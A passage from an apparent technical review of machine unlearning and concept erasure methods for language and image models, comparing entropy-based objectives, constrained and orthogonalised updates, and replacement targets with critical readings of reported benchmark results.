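| PDU | 0.002 | 0.511 | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.571 | 0.811 |
| PALU | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.812 | 0.924 | 0.616 | 0.866 |

PALU had the highest utility of the edited models, close to that of a retrained model, and on Llama 2 its text was far more fluent than PDU's. On a set of books, PDU cut the score for retained knowledge from 0.691 to 0.071, while PALU cut it only to 0.616. PDU did much worse in these tests than in its own paper, so its results seem to depend heavily on the settings.

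Zhai and colleagues also describe PALU's forget quality on Llama 2 as 13 per cent better than that of its strongest rival (0.713 against 0.628). But forget quality is a p-value, and at both values the test found no clear difference from the retrained model. The same is true of their test of token positions, where forget quality was 0.713 for the first three sensitive tokens, 0.628 for all tokens and 0.112 for three random tokens, all above 0.05.

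The number of candidates had a clearer effect. Flattening only the most likely token destroyed the model's utility, and results levelled off at about 5,000 candidates. Zhai and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to probability shifting to synonyms. That would explain poor forgetting, but not why the model stopped working on other questions.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also maximises entropy only at the tokens that carry the knowledge, and calculates the entropy from the most likely candidates. Those candidates are enough because both the original and the edited model put most of their probability on a small set of tokens at those positions. The edited model is uncertain among a few candidates but still rules out most of the vocabulary.

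### High entropy does not change the order

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24, and the first is the forbidden answer. The entropy is 1.3851 nats, which is 99.9 per cent of the maximum for four tokens, log 4 = 1.3863. Many systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and these would return the forbidden answer every time.

Sampling at random would return the forbidden token 27 per cent of the time. Many systems sample at a lower temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 0.1 the forbidden token's probability rises to 48 per cent, and at T = 0.01 it rises to 99.95 per cent. The four logits differ by less than 0.12, but a low temperature magnifies the differences.

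High entropy removes the model's confidence in the answer but can leave the order of the candidates intact, so with a large vocabulary the answer can have a tiny probability and still rank first. PDU's bound also allows this, since it limits the highest probability without determining which token has it.

This did not happen on a large scale in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Only 3 to 5 per cent of the words in the true answers appeared, in order, in the edited model's outputs, so the correct tokens were mostly no longer ranked first. The loss function does not guarantee this, so a developer would have to check the ranking separately.

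### The case for minimising entropy

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, train in the opposite direction. They want the model to give nearly the same harmless answer each time, so that asking repeatedly reveals nothing more. Their loss is

L = L_unlearn + λ_f · H_forget + λ_r · H_retain

L_unlearn is the loss from an existing unlearning method, here NPO, and the H terms are average entropies on the forget and retained questions. A positive λ_f lowers entropy on the forget questions, while a small negative λ_r keeps answers to the retained questions varied. At generation time, the system also switches to greedy decoding when the model's average confidence is above a threshold.

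They developed this after finding that greedy decoding hides leaks. In one test, greedy answers from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter suggested that the knowledge was gone. Sampled answers revealed some of it, and for 38 per cent of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the chance of a leak was above 10 per cent. This limit also depends on the number of samples. Even if none of 1,024 samples leaks, the 95 per cent limit is about 0.3 per cent.

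On TOFU with the small model Phi-1.5, adding the entropy term to NPO barely changed how much the greedy answers overlapped with the true ones (0.20, compared with 0.22 for NPO alone). Its benefit was that the variation between sampled answers fell towards zero as λ_f increased, and so did the chance that an unusual sample would contain the information being removed. Scholten and colleagues found no link between λ_f and the model's utility.

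Minimising entropy is safe only if another loss has already moved the model away from the answer. In the four-token example, it would push the probability of the forbidden answer from 0.27 towards 1. It can also concentrate probability on a false answer. Yuan and colleagues worry that people will believe and spread plausible wrong answers, and a model with low entropy would give everyone the same one.

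Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, agree that developers should test many samples but reject this remedy. They argue that a model should keep its variety and never produce the sensitive tokens. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers, and it rose sharply with k for almost every method they tested. They suggest that one early token is often enough to cause a leak, because once the sampler happens to pick the first part of a secret, the model becomes confident about the rest. This supports PALU's focus on the start of a sensitive passage.

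One of their examples also shows that a model may not remember an answer even if it leaks at least once in many samples. The question asked which bus route would replace route 666, and the answer was 669. Three edited models did not output 669 under greedy decoding but produced it at least once in 64 samples. So did the retrained model, which had never seen the article.

### Capping entropy in an image model

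Near-uniform predictions cause a different problem in image models that generate tokens. Each token still decodes to a piece of a picture, but when tokens are drawn almost at random, the pieces do not fit together. *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as blur and chaotic textures and treats it as a failure, whereas a ruined picture is the goal of the diffusion methods that aim for noise.

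SACE edits Infinity, a text-to-image model that works from coarse to fine. Infinity first predicts a single token for the whole picture, then fills in finer and finer grids. Yang and colleagues measured how much attention the model pays to the words of the prompt at each stage. Most of it fell on the first token, so they train only that stage to forget. The loss is

L = ‖z(c*) − t‖² + λ · max(0, H − H_max)

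Here z(c*) is the vector of logits for a prompt with the unwanted concept, such as "nude woman", and H is the entropy of the resulting prediction. The target t is (1−η)·z(c*) + η·z(c), where c is a matching neutral prompt, and training holds t fixed at each step. If η is between 0 and 1, the first term pulls the logits for "nude woman" towards those for the neutral prompt, so high entropy is only a possible side effect of the edit. The second term penalises entropy above the cap, H_max = 0.4, whereas BLADE's loss penalises entropy below a floor. A further loss keeps the logits for neutral prompts close to the original model's.

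How strict the cap is depends on what H covers. Yang and colleagues define H over the whole vocabulary, where 0.4 nats is the entropy of about 1.5 equally likely tokens. But Infinity predicts each token as a string of separate bits, and the entropy of one bit is at most 0.69 nats. If the cap applies to each bit, the more likely value of that bit only needs a probability of about 86 per cent.

Yang and colleagues varied the weight λ and tested the edited models on 285 prompts written to provoke nudity. The unedited Infinity model produced nudity for 67.4 per cent of them. They calculated FID on images from ordinary prompts, so it measures general image quality.

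| Weight of the cap, λ | Prompts that produced nudity (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cap) | 54.0 | 23.1 |
| 0.05 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| 0.1 | 55.4 | 23.3 |

At the middle setting, the cap prevented nudity on 27 more of the 285 prompts than training without it. Yang and colleagues explain that a flat prediction still occasionally produces the unwanted concept, while a heavy penalty keeps the model at its original, confident prediction. Both explanations are plausible, but the benefit is not large, and it disappears when λ doubles.

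The table also does not support the claim about chaotic textures. FID barely changed, and it does not cover pictures of the unwanted concept. As evidence, Yang and colleagues show a broken picture from a diffusion-model method applied at every stage, but high entropy is only one possible reason the picture broke.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble in *EAR* with Janus-Pro, which generates a picture patch by patch. A method taken from diffusion models damaged the images, and erasing "nudity" had no effect on prompts containing the word "naked". They trained the model towards a substitute concept instead.

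### When to flatten and when to sharpen

The choice depends partly on how users generate answers from the model. The table gives the chance that a forbidden one-token answer appears under greedy decoding, and the chance that it appears at least once in 1,024 samples at normal temperature.

| Prediction | Greedy decoding | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Four near-equal candidates, answer first at 0.27 | Always | Almost certain |
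| 5,000 near-equal candidates, answer barely first | Always | 19% |
| 32,000 near-equal candidates, answer barely first | Always | 3% |
| Harmless token at 0.99, answer at 0.01 | Never | Almost certain |
| Harmless token at 0.999999, answer at 0.000001 | Never | 0.1% |

Whether a model reveals the answer depends on the answer's rank under greedy decoding and on its probability under repeated sampling, and entropy is a poor guide to either. The fourth prediction has very low entropy, yet enough repeated sampling will still reveal the answer, so Scholten and colleagues' approach needs an extremely sharp peak. A flat prediction over the whole vocabulary resists sampling well, especially for longer answers. A specific three-token answer, with each token at a probability of 1 in 32,000, would come up about once in 3 × 10¹³ attempts.

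A uniform prediction makes the output useless, but it avoids confident falsehoods. This is acceptable if the developer only needs the secret to disappear, but it is a poor choice for an assistant that should answer politely or an image model that should still draw the rest of the scene. Scholten and colleagues and Yang and colleagues argue that the model needs a sharp prediction of something harmless in those cases.

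A language model can also return an empty answer. The model in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* typically responds to forget questions with only end-of-text tokens. This prediction has almost no entropy and contains no gibberish or invented facts. The developer can display a fixed message in place of the empty answer.

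## What happens to the retained classes

A generator uses mostly the same weights for every class. In the CIFAR-10 model that Heng and Soh edited, the label only adjusts features inside each block of the network, so the weights that draw the sky behind an airplane also help draw it behind a bird. Ordinary training trains those weights to predict noise from the shapes in a picture, while noise training trains them to ignore the shapes whenever the label is "airplane". Only the label distinguishes the two tasks, and until the network has learned to use it that way, training on one task can worsen performance on the other.

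### When two losses conflict

Let r be the gradient of the loss on the retained classes and f the gradient of the forget loss. A small training step of size η against f changes the retained loss by about −η·(r·f), where r·f is the dot product of the two gradients. If r·f is negative, the gradients conflict and the retained loss rises.

Most methods train on the sum of the retained loss and the forget loss, which can fail when one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose a model has two weights, the retained loss has gradient r = (1, 0), and the forget loss has gradient f = (−1.8, 2.4). The gradients sum to (−0.8, 2.4). A step against this sum lowers the forget loss but raises the retained loss, because the sum's dot product with r is −0.8. If f were a third as long, the sum would be (0.4, 0.8) and both losses would fall.

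### Weight penalty and replay

Selective Amnesia protects the retained classes with its weight penalty and replay. Heng and Soh varied the penalty's strength, λ, and tried training without replay. FID, precision and recall in the table cover the nine retained classes of CIFAR-10.

| Training | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
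| λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| λ = 50 | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 |
| λ = 100 | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| λ = 10, no replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

Replay matters most for preserving the retained classes. With only the penalty, the model produced almost no realistic pictures. One likely reason is that the penalty accurately approximates the change in the model's output only near the original weights, and 20,000 training steps can move the weights well beyond that region.

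With replay, a stronger penalty mainly improved realism. However, classifier entropy fell when λ rose above 10, which may indicate the leak of airplane information described earlier. The airplane probability supports this interpretation only at λ = 100, since it was slightly lower at λ = 50 than at λ = 10.

At λ = 10 and above, the edited models have a better FID than the original, which is odd because the procedure should at best preserve image quality. Precision rose while recall fell, so the pictures became more realistic but less varied, and the combined effect on FID looks like an improvement. Heng and Soh suspect slight overfitting. Guidance may also contribute, because if they generated the replay pictures with the guidance they used elsewhere, the model was training on cleaner and more typical versions of its own output.

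As a control, Wu and colleagues continued ordinary training on the nine retained classes with no forget loss. The model still drew airplanes, with a probability of 0.96, but its FID fell from 9.63 to 8.21 and its recall from 0.79 to 0.77. Extra training can therefore produce the whole improvement in FID, so 8.21 is a fairer benchmark for an edited model than 9.63. By that benchmark, their rerun of Selective Amnesia did no measurable harm to FID (8.19), though its recall was lower still, at 0.75.

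The loss of variety was larger on STL-10, where recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713 and FID rose from 14.5 to 18.0. Heng and Soh attribute this to the small replay set of 5,000 pictures. The size of the set can't be the whole explanation, because 5,000 pictures are 38 per cent of the STL-10 training data but only 10 per cent of CIFAR-10's, and variety fell much less on CIFAR-10.

### EraseDiff's constrained update

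Wu and colleagues designed EraseDiff to deal with the conflict at every step. They copy the model, train the copy on the forget loss for K steps, and measure the gap between the current model's forget loss and the copy's. Let f now be the gradient of that gap. The update δ is the vector closest to r that still closes the gap at a minimum rate, f·δ ≥ η‖f‖². The solution is

δ = r + μ·f, with μ = max(0, η − (r·f)/‖f‖²)

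If following r already closes the gap fast enough, μ is zero and the step is ordinary training on the retained classes. Otherwise the rule adds just enough of f to reach the required rate. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, r·f is −1.8 and ‖f‖² is 9, so μ is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the update is (0.46, 0.72). Its dot products with r and f are 0.46 and 0.9, so both losses fall. Forgetting is slower than with the plain sum r + f, whose dot product with f is 7.2.

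The constraint guarantees forgetting but not retention. If f were (−3, 0), directly opposed to r, the update would be (−0.3, 0) and the retained loss would rise. A larger η makes this more likely, and Wu and colleagues found in their ablation that FID tended to rise with both η and K. They prove that the method ends at a Pareto optimum, where neither loss can improve without worsening the other. This doesn't ensure a good balance between forgetting and retention, because a model that forgets almost nothing can also be Pareto optimal.

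To show the conflict, Wu and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between the update and each gradient while removing airplanes from the CIFAR-10 model. A positive value means the step lowers the corresponding loss. With the plain sum, the two curves alternated, and one tended to be negative when the other was positive. With EraseDiff, both were mostly positive. The constraint nearly guarantees this for the forget gradient, so the curve for the retained classes is the informative one.

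The effect on image quality is harder to establish because the main comparison has no entry for the plain sum. The nearest equivalent is SalUn, which trains on a sum of two losses but changes only half of the weights. With another class as the target, EraseDiff had an FID of 8.66 and a recall of 0.77, compared with 9.16 and 0.76 for SalUn. But it also left an airplane probability of 0.24, compared with 0.07 for SalUn, so it may have disturbed the retained classes less only because it forgot less. With noise as the target, EraseDiff had the best FID in the comparison, 7.61, but a recall of only 0.72.

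### Making the gradients orthogonal

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) changes the loss to reduce the conflict and doesn't use a noise target. Its f is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget class, so a step against f would make the model better at that class. Similar classes have similar gradients. When Mandal and Gottwald replaced golden retrievers with Labrador retrievers in a large image model, the cosine similarity between r and f was about 0.8 before the edit. Reversed training on golden retrievers would therefore have undone much of what the model knew about Labradors.

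An earlier remedy, gradient surgery, removes the shared part before each step. In Mandal and Gottwald's version, the model follows r − ((r·f)/‖f‖²)·f, which is at right angles to f. At a cosine of 0.8, this leaves 60 per cent of the length of r. UNO (unlearning via orthogonalization) instead adds a penalty to the retained loss:

L = L_r + β·cos²(r, f)

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, so that a small step on the retained classes neither teaches nor removes the forget class. Minimising it requires second derivatives, because the gradients themselves have to change:

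θ ← θ − η·r − 2βη · (r·f)/(‖r‖²‖f‖²) · [H_r·f̄ + H_f·r̄]

H_r and H_f are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses, f̄ is f without its component along r, and r̄ is r without its component along f. Software can multiply these matrices by a vector without storing them, so the method remains feasible for large models. A variant, UNO-S, alternates this step with gradient surgery.

Mandal and Gottwald ran each method ten times on three tasks. They removed the digit 1 from a VAE trained on MNIST, removed male faces from a VAE trained on CelebA's celebrity photographs, and replaced golden retrievers in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The reported times are the number of seconds until the frequency of the forget class fell below a set threshold.

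| Task | Original FID | Surgery, FID | Surgery, time (s) | UNO, FID | UNO, time (s) | UNO-S, FID | UNO-S, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 20.7 | 23.0 | 1.02 | 21.8 | 0.055 | 21.8 | 0.041 |
| Male faces | 166.3 | 176.0 | Not reached | 174.3 | 0.53 | 177.1 | 0.28 |
| Golden retrievers | 12.7 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 6.5 |

The clearest benefit is speed on the two VAEs. Retention hardly differs between the three methods, and on ImageNet the gaps are within the variation between runs. All three did far better than reversed training, which raised FID on MNIST to 612.3 on its own and to 266.9 when alternated with ordinary steps. The faces are a weak test of quality because the original model's FID was already 166.3.

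It is also unclear how much the orthogonality explains. The cosine similarity also fell during gradient surgery, which does not penalise it, and in UNO it stopped falling after about three steps.

FID missed some of the side effects. After male faces were removed, the remaining faces had broader smiles and more eye make-up, even when the original face was female. In the ImageNet model, pictures of other classes changed considerably but stayed in their class, and FID did not worsen. FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it can't detect that the same starting noise now produces a different dog.

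### Weighting by time step

SAFEMax's schedule protects the retained classes by weakening the forget loss at high noise levels. For airplanes, Spartalis and colleagues report that the schedule improved FID by 5.62 per cent, to 13.11, so FID was about 13.9 without it. This result covers one class and apparently one run.

When the ten CIFAR-10 classes were removed one at a time, the mean FID on the other nine was 16.74 for SAFEMax, 16.76 for SalUn and 17.71 for Selective Amnesia. SAFEMax's ten FIDs run from 13.11 to 18.20, with a standard deviation of 1.48, slightly more than SalUn's 1.27 and Selective Amnesia's 1.29. Spartalis and colleagues print 0.32 for SAFEMax, which wrongly makes it look much more consistent than the other two. Their figures for those two methods match the individual FIDs.

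Most of this spread comes from the choice of class. All three methods had their lowest FID when they removed airplanes, so it makes sense to compare them class by class. SAFEMax beat SalUn on four classes and lost on six. The average difference was 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.29, so the results give no reason to prefer either method. SAFEMax had a lower FID than Selective Amnesia on all ten classes, by 0.97 on average, with a standard error of about 0.19. The cause of this difference is uncertain because SAFEMax trains on real photographs, while Selective Amnesia was designed to replay generated images.

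Differences between laboratories are much larger. For Selective Amnesia on airplanes, Heng and Soh reported an FID of 9.08, Wu and colleagues 8.19, and Spartalis and colleagues 14.29. The comparison by Spartalis and colleagues lists only edited models, so we can't calculate how much damage any of the three methods did. Since removing airplanes gave the lowest FID for all three methods, the many ablations that remove only airplanes may make retention look easier than it is.

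### When the retained data is missing

A developer may no longer have the original pictures from the retained classes. Li and colleagues tested this case on their image completion models by training instead on pictures from classes in neither the forget set nor the retained set. The table gives FID for the larger gap, which covers a quarter of each picture.

| Model | Retained, original model | Retained, real data | Retained, substitutes | Forget, real data | Forget, substitutes |
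|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 12.2 | 13.4 | 17.9 | 107.9 | 75.5 |
| VQ-GAN | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.6 | 83.4 | 69.7 |
| MAE | 56.7 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 153.0 | 133.8 |

With substitute images, the damage to the diffusion model's retained classes grew from 1.2 points to 5.7, and less of the forget set was removed. Li and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair only for the MAE. The substitutes also came from the same datasets as the images they replaced, which made the test easier.

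This test also indicates what happens to classes that a developer leaves out of training. The main diffusion experiment used 50 of the 365 scene classes as the retained set and another 50 as the forget set, and its scores do not cover the other 265. In the test with substitutes, Li and colleagues scored the model on classes it was not trained on during the edit, and performance on those classes dropped more.

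The balance between the two losses mattered less than the data. In the small test of α, the weight of the forget loss, the MAE behaved much like the VQ-GAN described earlier. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 increased the MAE's FID from 113.6 to only 116.7 on the retained classes, and from 179.0 to 213.0 on the forget classes. Li and colleagues chose α = 0.25.

### Damage to similar concepts

Classes that resemble the forget class should degrade first because they share the most with it. Heng and Soh checked for this in Stable Diffusion after training it to generate ordinary middle-aged women for the prompt "Angelina Jolie". Jennifer Aniston's face changed slightly, while Oprah Winfrey's and Jackie Chan's hardly changed. Heng and Soh suggest that the model associates Aniston more closely with Jolie because the two look more alike.

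When Heng and Soh trained only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, Aniston looked the same as before. But this narrower edit generalised less well to prompts that evoke Jolie without naming her. Training all the layers, by contrast, changed the images generated from a prompt for Maleficent, a film character Jolie played. Heng and Soh therefore recommend training every layer for broad removal and only the cross-attention layers when similar people must stay intact.

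This evidence consists of sample pictures of three people, and the target was ordinary portraits, so it doesn't show how far the effects of a noise target would spread. The CIFAR-10 experiments do use noise, but they pool the nine retained classes into one FID, which could hide damage to birds, for example, when airplanes are removed.

### TILDE: retention as part of the target

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, argue that most methods never specify what the edited model should produce, and so leave retention to chance. TILDE (tilt-based distributional erasure) starts from a definition. Let V(x) measure how strongly a picture x shows the unwanted concept. Among all models whose average V is below a limit, the target is the one closest to the original, measured by KL divergence from the new distribution to the old and averaged over prompts y. The solution is

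p_new(x|y) = p_old(x|y) · exp(−β·V(x)) / Z(y)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(y) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Pictures without the concept have V = 0, so they keep their proportions. Suppose the prompt "a yellow cartoon mouse" gives Pikachu half the time, a field mouse 30 per cent of the time and a toy mouse 20 per cent. If the penalty divides Pikachu's weight by 100, the new shares are 1.0, 59.4 and 39.6 per cent, and the two mice remain in the ratio 3 to 2.

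A prompt that names Pikachu needs a far stronger penalty. If 99.9 per cent of its pictures show Pikachu, dividing the weight of those pictures by 100 still leaves Pikachu in 91 per cent of the results. The target also excludes noise in practice, because it only reweights pictures that the original model could produce.

George and colleagues measure V with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. V is zero up to a similarity of 0.22 and rises exponentially above it. They train small added weight matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as follows:

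1. Generate a picture from a prompt that contains the concept.
2. At a sample of the denoising steps, estimate the finished picture and calculate how V would change if the intermediate picture changed.
3. Adjust the added weights so that the edited model departs from the original in the direction that lowers V. A small extra network corrects for errors in the estimate.

If the estimated picture is below the threshold, the penalty asks for no departure from the original model.

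They compared TILDE with ten other methods, using a vision-language model to judge whether each picture showed what it should. The table includes four of the ten: ESD-x, from Gandikota and colleagues; Concept Ablation, which maps the concept to a chosen substitute; MACE, which edits the model's handling of the prompt; and EraseDiff. Each cell gives the scores for objects, then characters and celebrities, then artistic styles. The original model's accuracy was 0.89.

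| Method | Share forgotten | Accuracy on related concepts | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.77 / 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.55 / 0.82 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.61 / 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.59 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.87 / 0.87 |
| MACE | 0.44 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.22 / 0.01 |
| EraseDiff | 0.39 / 0.52 / 0.32 | 0.83 / 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.88 |
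| TILDE | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.87 / 0.84 |

TILDE combines strong forgetting with good retention more reliably than the other methods, although Concept Ablation comes close on characters and styles. EraseDiff preserved related concepts better in all three groups but forgot far less. Even with TILDE, accuracy on related characters was only 0.64, while accuracy on unrelated concepts stayed near the original level. Testing only unrelated prompts would miss nearly all of this damage. FID would not reveal it either. For styles, Concept Ablation had a better FID than TILDE (7.3 against 9.6) but lower accuracy on related styles.

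In tests on Pikachu, removing the threshold meant that every picture received some penalty, and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.08 on related concepts and from 0.88 to 0.49 on unrelated ones. When the model was trained only to minimise V, forgetting stayed at 0.98 but accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to 0.33. George and colleagues attribute this drop to the model collapsing onto a few safe pictures.

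TILDE's target leaves unchanged any pictures of other cartoon characters whose CLIP scores fall below the threshold, but training on Pikachu prompts still changes weights that those characters use. Adding prompts for related concepts to the training raised accuracy on those concepts from 0.76 to 0.84, and adding general prompts instead raised it to 0.82, with almost no reduction in forgetting.

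## Noise compared with a realistic replacement

A developer can train the model to produce an ordinary picture instead of noise when it receives a forbidden request. Methods for text-to-image models usually do this, although few experiments compare the two targets directly.

### Where the replacement comes from

SalUn, from Fan and colleagues, redirects the forget class to another label. It corrupts a real airplane photograph to x_t and minimises

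‖ε_θ(x_t, c′, t) − ε_θ(x_t, c_f, t)‖²

where c_f is "airplane" and c′ is another label, such as "truck". When this gap is small, the model responds to "airplane" as it does to "truck". The edited model makes both predictions, so training could also close the gap by moving "truck" towards "airplane". Ordinary training on the retained classes counteracts this. SalUn changes only the half of the weights to which the ordinary training loss on airplanes is most sensitive.

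Heng and Soh let the developer choose the replacement. On Stable Diffusion, they kept the Selective Amnesia loss but replaced the uniform noise with 1,000 pictures that the original model generated from a prompt such as "a middle aged man".

Gandikota and colleagues don't choose a replacement. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and trains the model's prediction to match

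ε_old(x_t, t) − η · [ε_old(x_t, c, t) − ε_old(x_t, t)]

ε_old is the frozen original model, whose prediction is unconditional when c is omitted, and η sets the strength. The formula is classifier-free guidance in reverse. With the introduction's conditional prediction of 0.5 and unconditional prediction of 0.2, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for η = 1 and −0.7 for η = 3. The formula comes from dividing each picture's original probability by p(c|x)^η, which lowers the relative probability of pictures that clearly show the concept.

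A larger η removes more of the concept but does more damage to other images. With η = 1, ESD cut the number of images with exposed body parts by 83 per cent, from 796 to 134, and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 per cent. With η = 10, the number of images fell by 92 per cent and the accuracy by 34 per cent. Whole object classes were harder to remove cleanly. Averaged over ten classes, accuracy fell from 78.2 per cent to 12.6 per cent on the erased class and to 63.2 per cent on the other nine. When churches were the erased class, the classifier still recognised 54.2 per cent of them, and in some pictures only the crosses had disappeared.

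Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, aim to make the requested concept c hard to guess from the picture x. They minimise the average of log p(c|x) over the pictures that the edited model generates for c. If the old model's unconditional distribution stands in for the new one's, this average equals KL(p_new(x|c)‖p_old(x)) plus a constant. It is smallest when a request for c gives the same mixture of pictures as an empty prompt. That mixture can still contain the concept. In a CIFAR-10 model that generates all ten classes equally often without a label, one "airplane" request in ten would still produce an airplane.

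### EraseDiff with both targets

Wu and colleagues made the only direct comparison on a class-conditional generator. They used EraseDiff, their constrained training method, to remove airplanes from a CIFAR-10 model, once with uniform noise as the target and once with another class. The table also includes the original model, a model trained further on only the retained classes, and their runs of Selective Amnesia and SalUn.

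| Method | Target | FID | Precision | Recall | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 9.63 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Further training on retained classes | None | 8.21 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| EraseDiff | Noise | 7.61 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| EraseDiff | Another class | 8.66 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Selective Amnesia | Noise | 8.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
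| SalUn | Another class | 9.16 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

These results are largely inconclusive. They cover one class, and Wu and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. The FIDs for the two EraseDiff targets differ by 1.05, while three laboratories' FIDs for Selective Amnesia on this class range from 8.19 to 14.29. When Spartalis and colleagues removed each of the ten classes in turn, SAFEMax, which uses noise, and SalUn had almost identical mean FIDs. The gap in recall may be more meaningful, since the noise run lost variety that further training alone preserved. But the recall gap between Selective Amnesia and SalUn is only 0.01. Wu and colleagues describe the choice of replacement as flexible and not their main concern.

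The airplane probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.22 with the noise target and 0.24 with another class as the target, but probably for different reasons. In the other runs with the noise target, classifier entropy stayed near 2.02 nats. If clear airplanes, at about 0.03 nats each, made up 22 per cent of the pictures, the average entropy could not exceed 0.78 × 2.30 + 0.22 × 0.03 ≈ 1.80. An average of 2.02 allows at most about 12 per cent, so the rest of the 0.22 must come from the airplane probability that the classifier assigns to static. With another class as the target, the pictures are realistic and the classifier is normally confident, so 0.24 suggests that about a quarter of the pictures still showed airplanes. The noise target may therefore have removed more airplanes than the scores indicate.

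### Why text-to-image models moved away from noise

A CIFAR-10 label names a single class, so noise destroys only what the developer wants to remove. The prompt "Brad Pitt laughing in a park" also includes a man, a laugh and a park, and noise would destroy all of them. Heng and Soh used pictures of ordinary people instead of noise so that the model would still produce relevant pictures.

Noise may also cause worse side effects on other prompts. Heng and Soh's edits slightly changed pictures of similar celebrities. If the target had been noise, the edits might have made those pictures grainy or broken, but Heng and Soh did not report testing this.

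The test of the replacement used 20 generated pictures for each of 50 prompts about each celebrity. A face detector found the faces, and a classifier trained on 2,306 celebrities estimated the probability that each face belonged to the person named. The comparison includes Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each picture away from the concept during generation without changing the model's weights.

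| Method | Pitt, no face found (%) | Pitt, average probability | Jolie, no face found (%) | Jolie, average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4 | 0.606 | 11.7 | 0.738 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14.1 | 0.005 | 11.9 | 0.033 |
| ESD | 34.7 | 0.020 | 32.6 | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8 | 0.075 | 4.4 | 0.077 |

Selective Amnesia produced the most pictures with faces but removed the celebrities' identities less completely than the other two methods. Most of its faces scored very low, but a few scored high. Heng and Soh thought only one of the five highest-scoring pictures for Brad Pitt might pass for him. About a third of ESD's pictures had no detectable face, and some had nothing to do with the prompt. A model that output noise would produce no faces and so would fail this test.

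In a second version, Heng and Soh replaced the two actors with clowns. The sample pictures show clowns in the requested settings, so the replacement doesn't have to resemble the original person. The scores in the table cover only the version with ordinary people.

### The weaker result on nudity

Heng and Soh then trained Stable Diffusion to produce "a person wearing clothes" for the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". They tested it on the 4,703 prompts Gandikota and colleagues had used, and by generating 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The table gives the total number of exposed body parts a detector found.

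| Method | 4,703 test prompts | "A photo of a naked person" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 809 | 3,845 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 204 | 1,363 |
| ESD | 133 | 254 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 768 |

Selective Amnesia removed 80 per cent of the exposed body parts when the prompt named nudity directly, but only 64 per cent on the test prompts. Many of the remaining nudes came from prompts that named an artist's style or a figure associated with nudity. The small number of training words can't fully explain this, since ESD trained on "nudity" alone and removed more. Heng and Soh suggest that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion benefit from using guidance, which is specific to this type of model.

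The result does not show that realistic replacements are weak in general. Wu and colleagues replaced nudity with "a photo of pokemon", and their model produced less nudity than ESD or Selective Amnesia. Its FID on ordinary prompts was 17.01, compared with 15.76 for ESD and 25.58 for Selective Amnesia.

### Choosing the replacement

Heng and Soh's method requires choosing the replacement by hand, which they list as a limitation. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice matters in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They took 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and removed one class from each group. For each removed class, they tried seven replacements: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. After each edit, they generated 500 pictures per class and counted how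 many a classifier recognised.

Synonyms did the least damage to other classes but removed the concept least effectively. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Close relatives that were not synonyms preserved the other classes best, for example when "English springer" was replaced with "Clumber spaniel" or "garbage truck" with "moving van". Every replacement mainly damaged classes similar to the one removed. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote", which the original model drew correctly only about 60 per cent of the time and which got worse no matter which concept was removed.

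Bui and colleagues then automated the choice. At each step, their method searches for the replacement c_t that maximises

‖ε_new(c_e) − ε_old(c_t)‖² + λ · ‖ε_new(c_t) − ε_old(c_t)‖²

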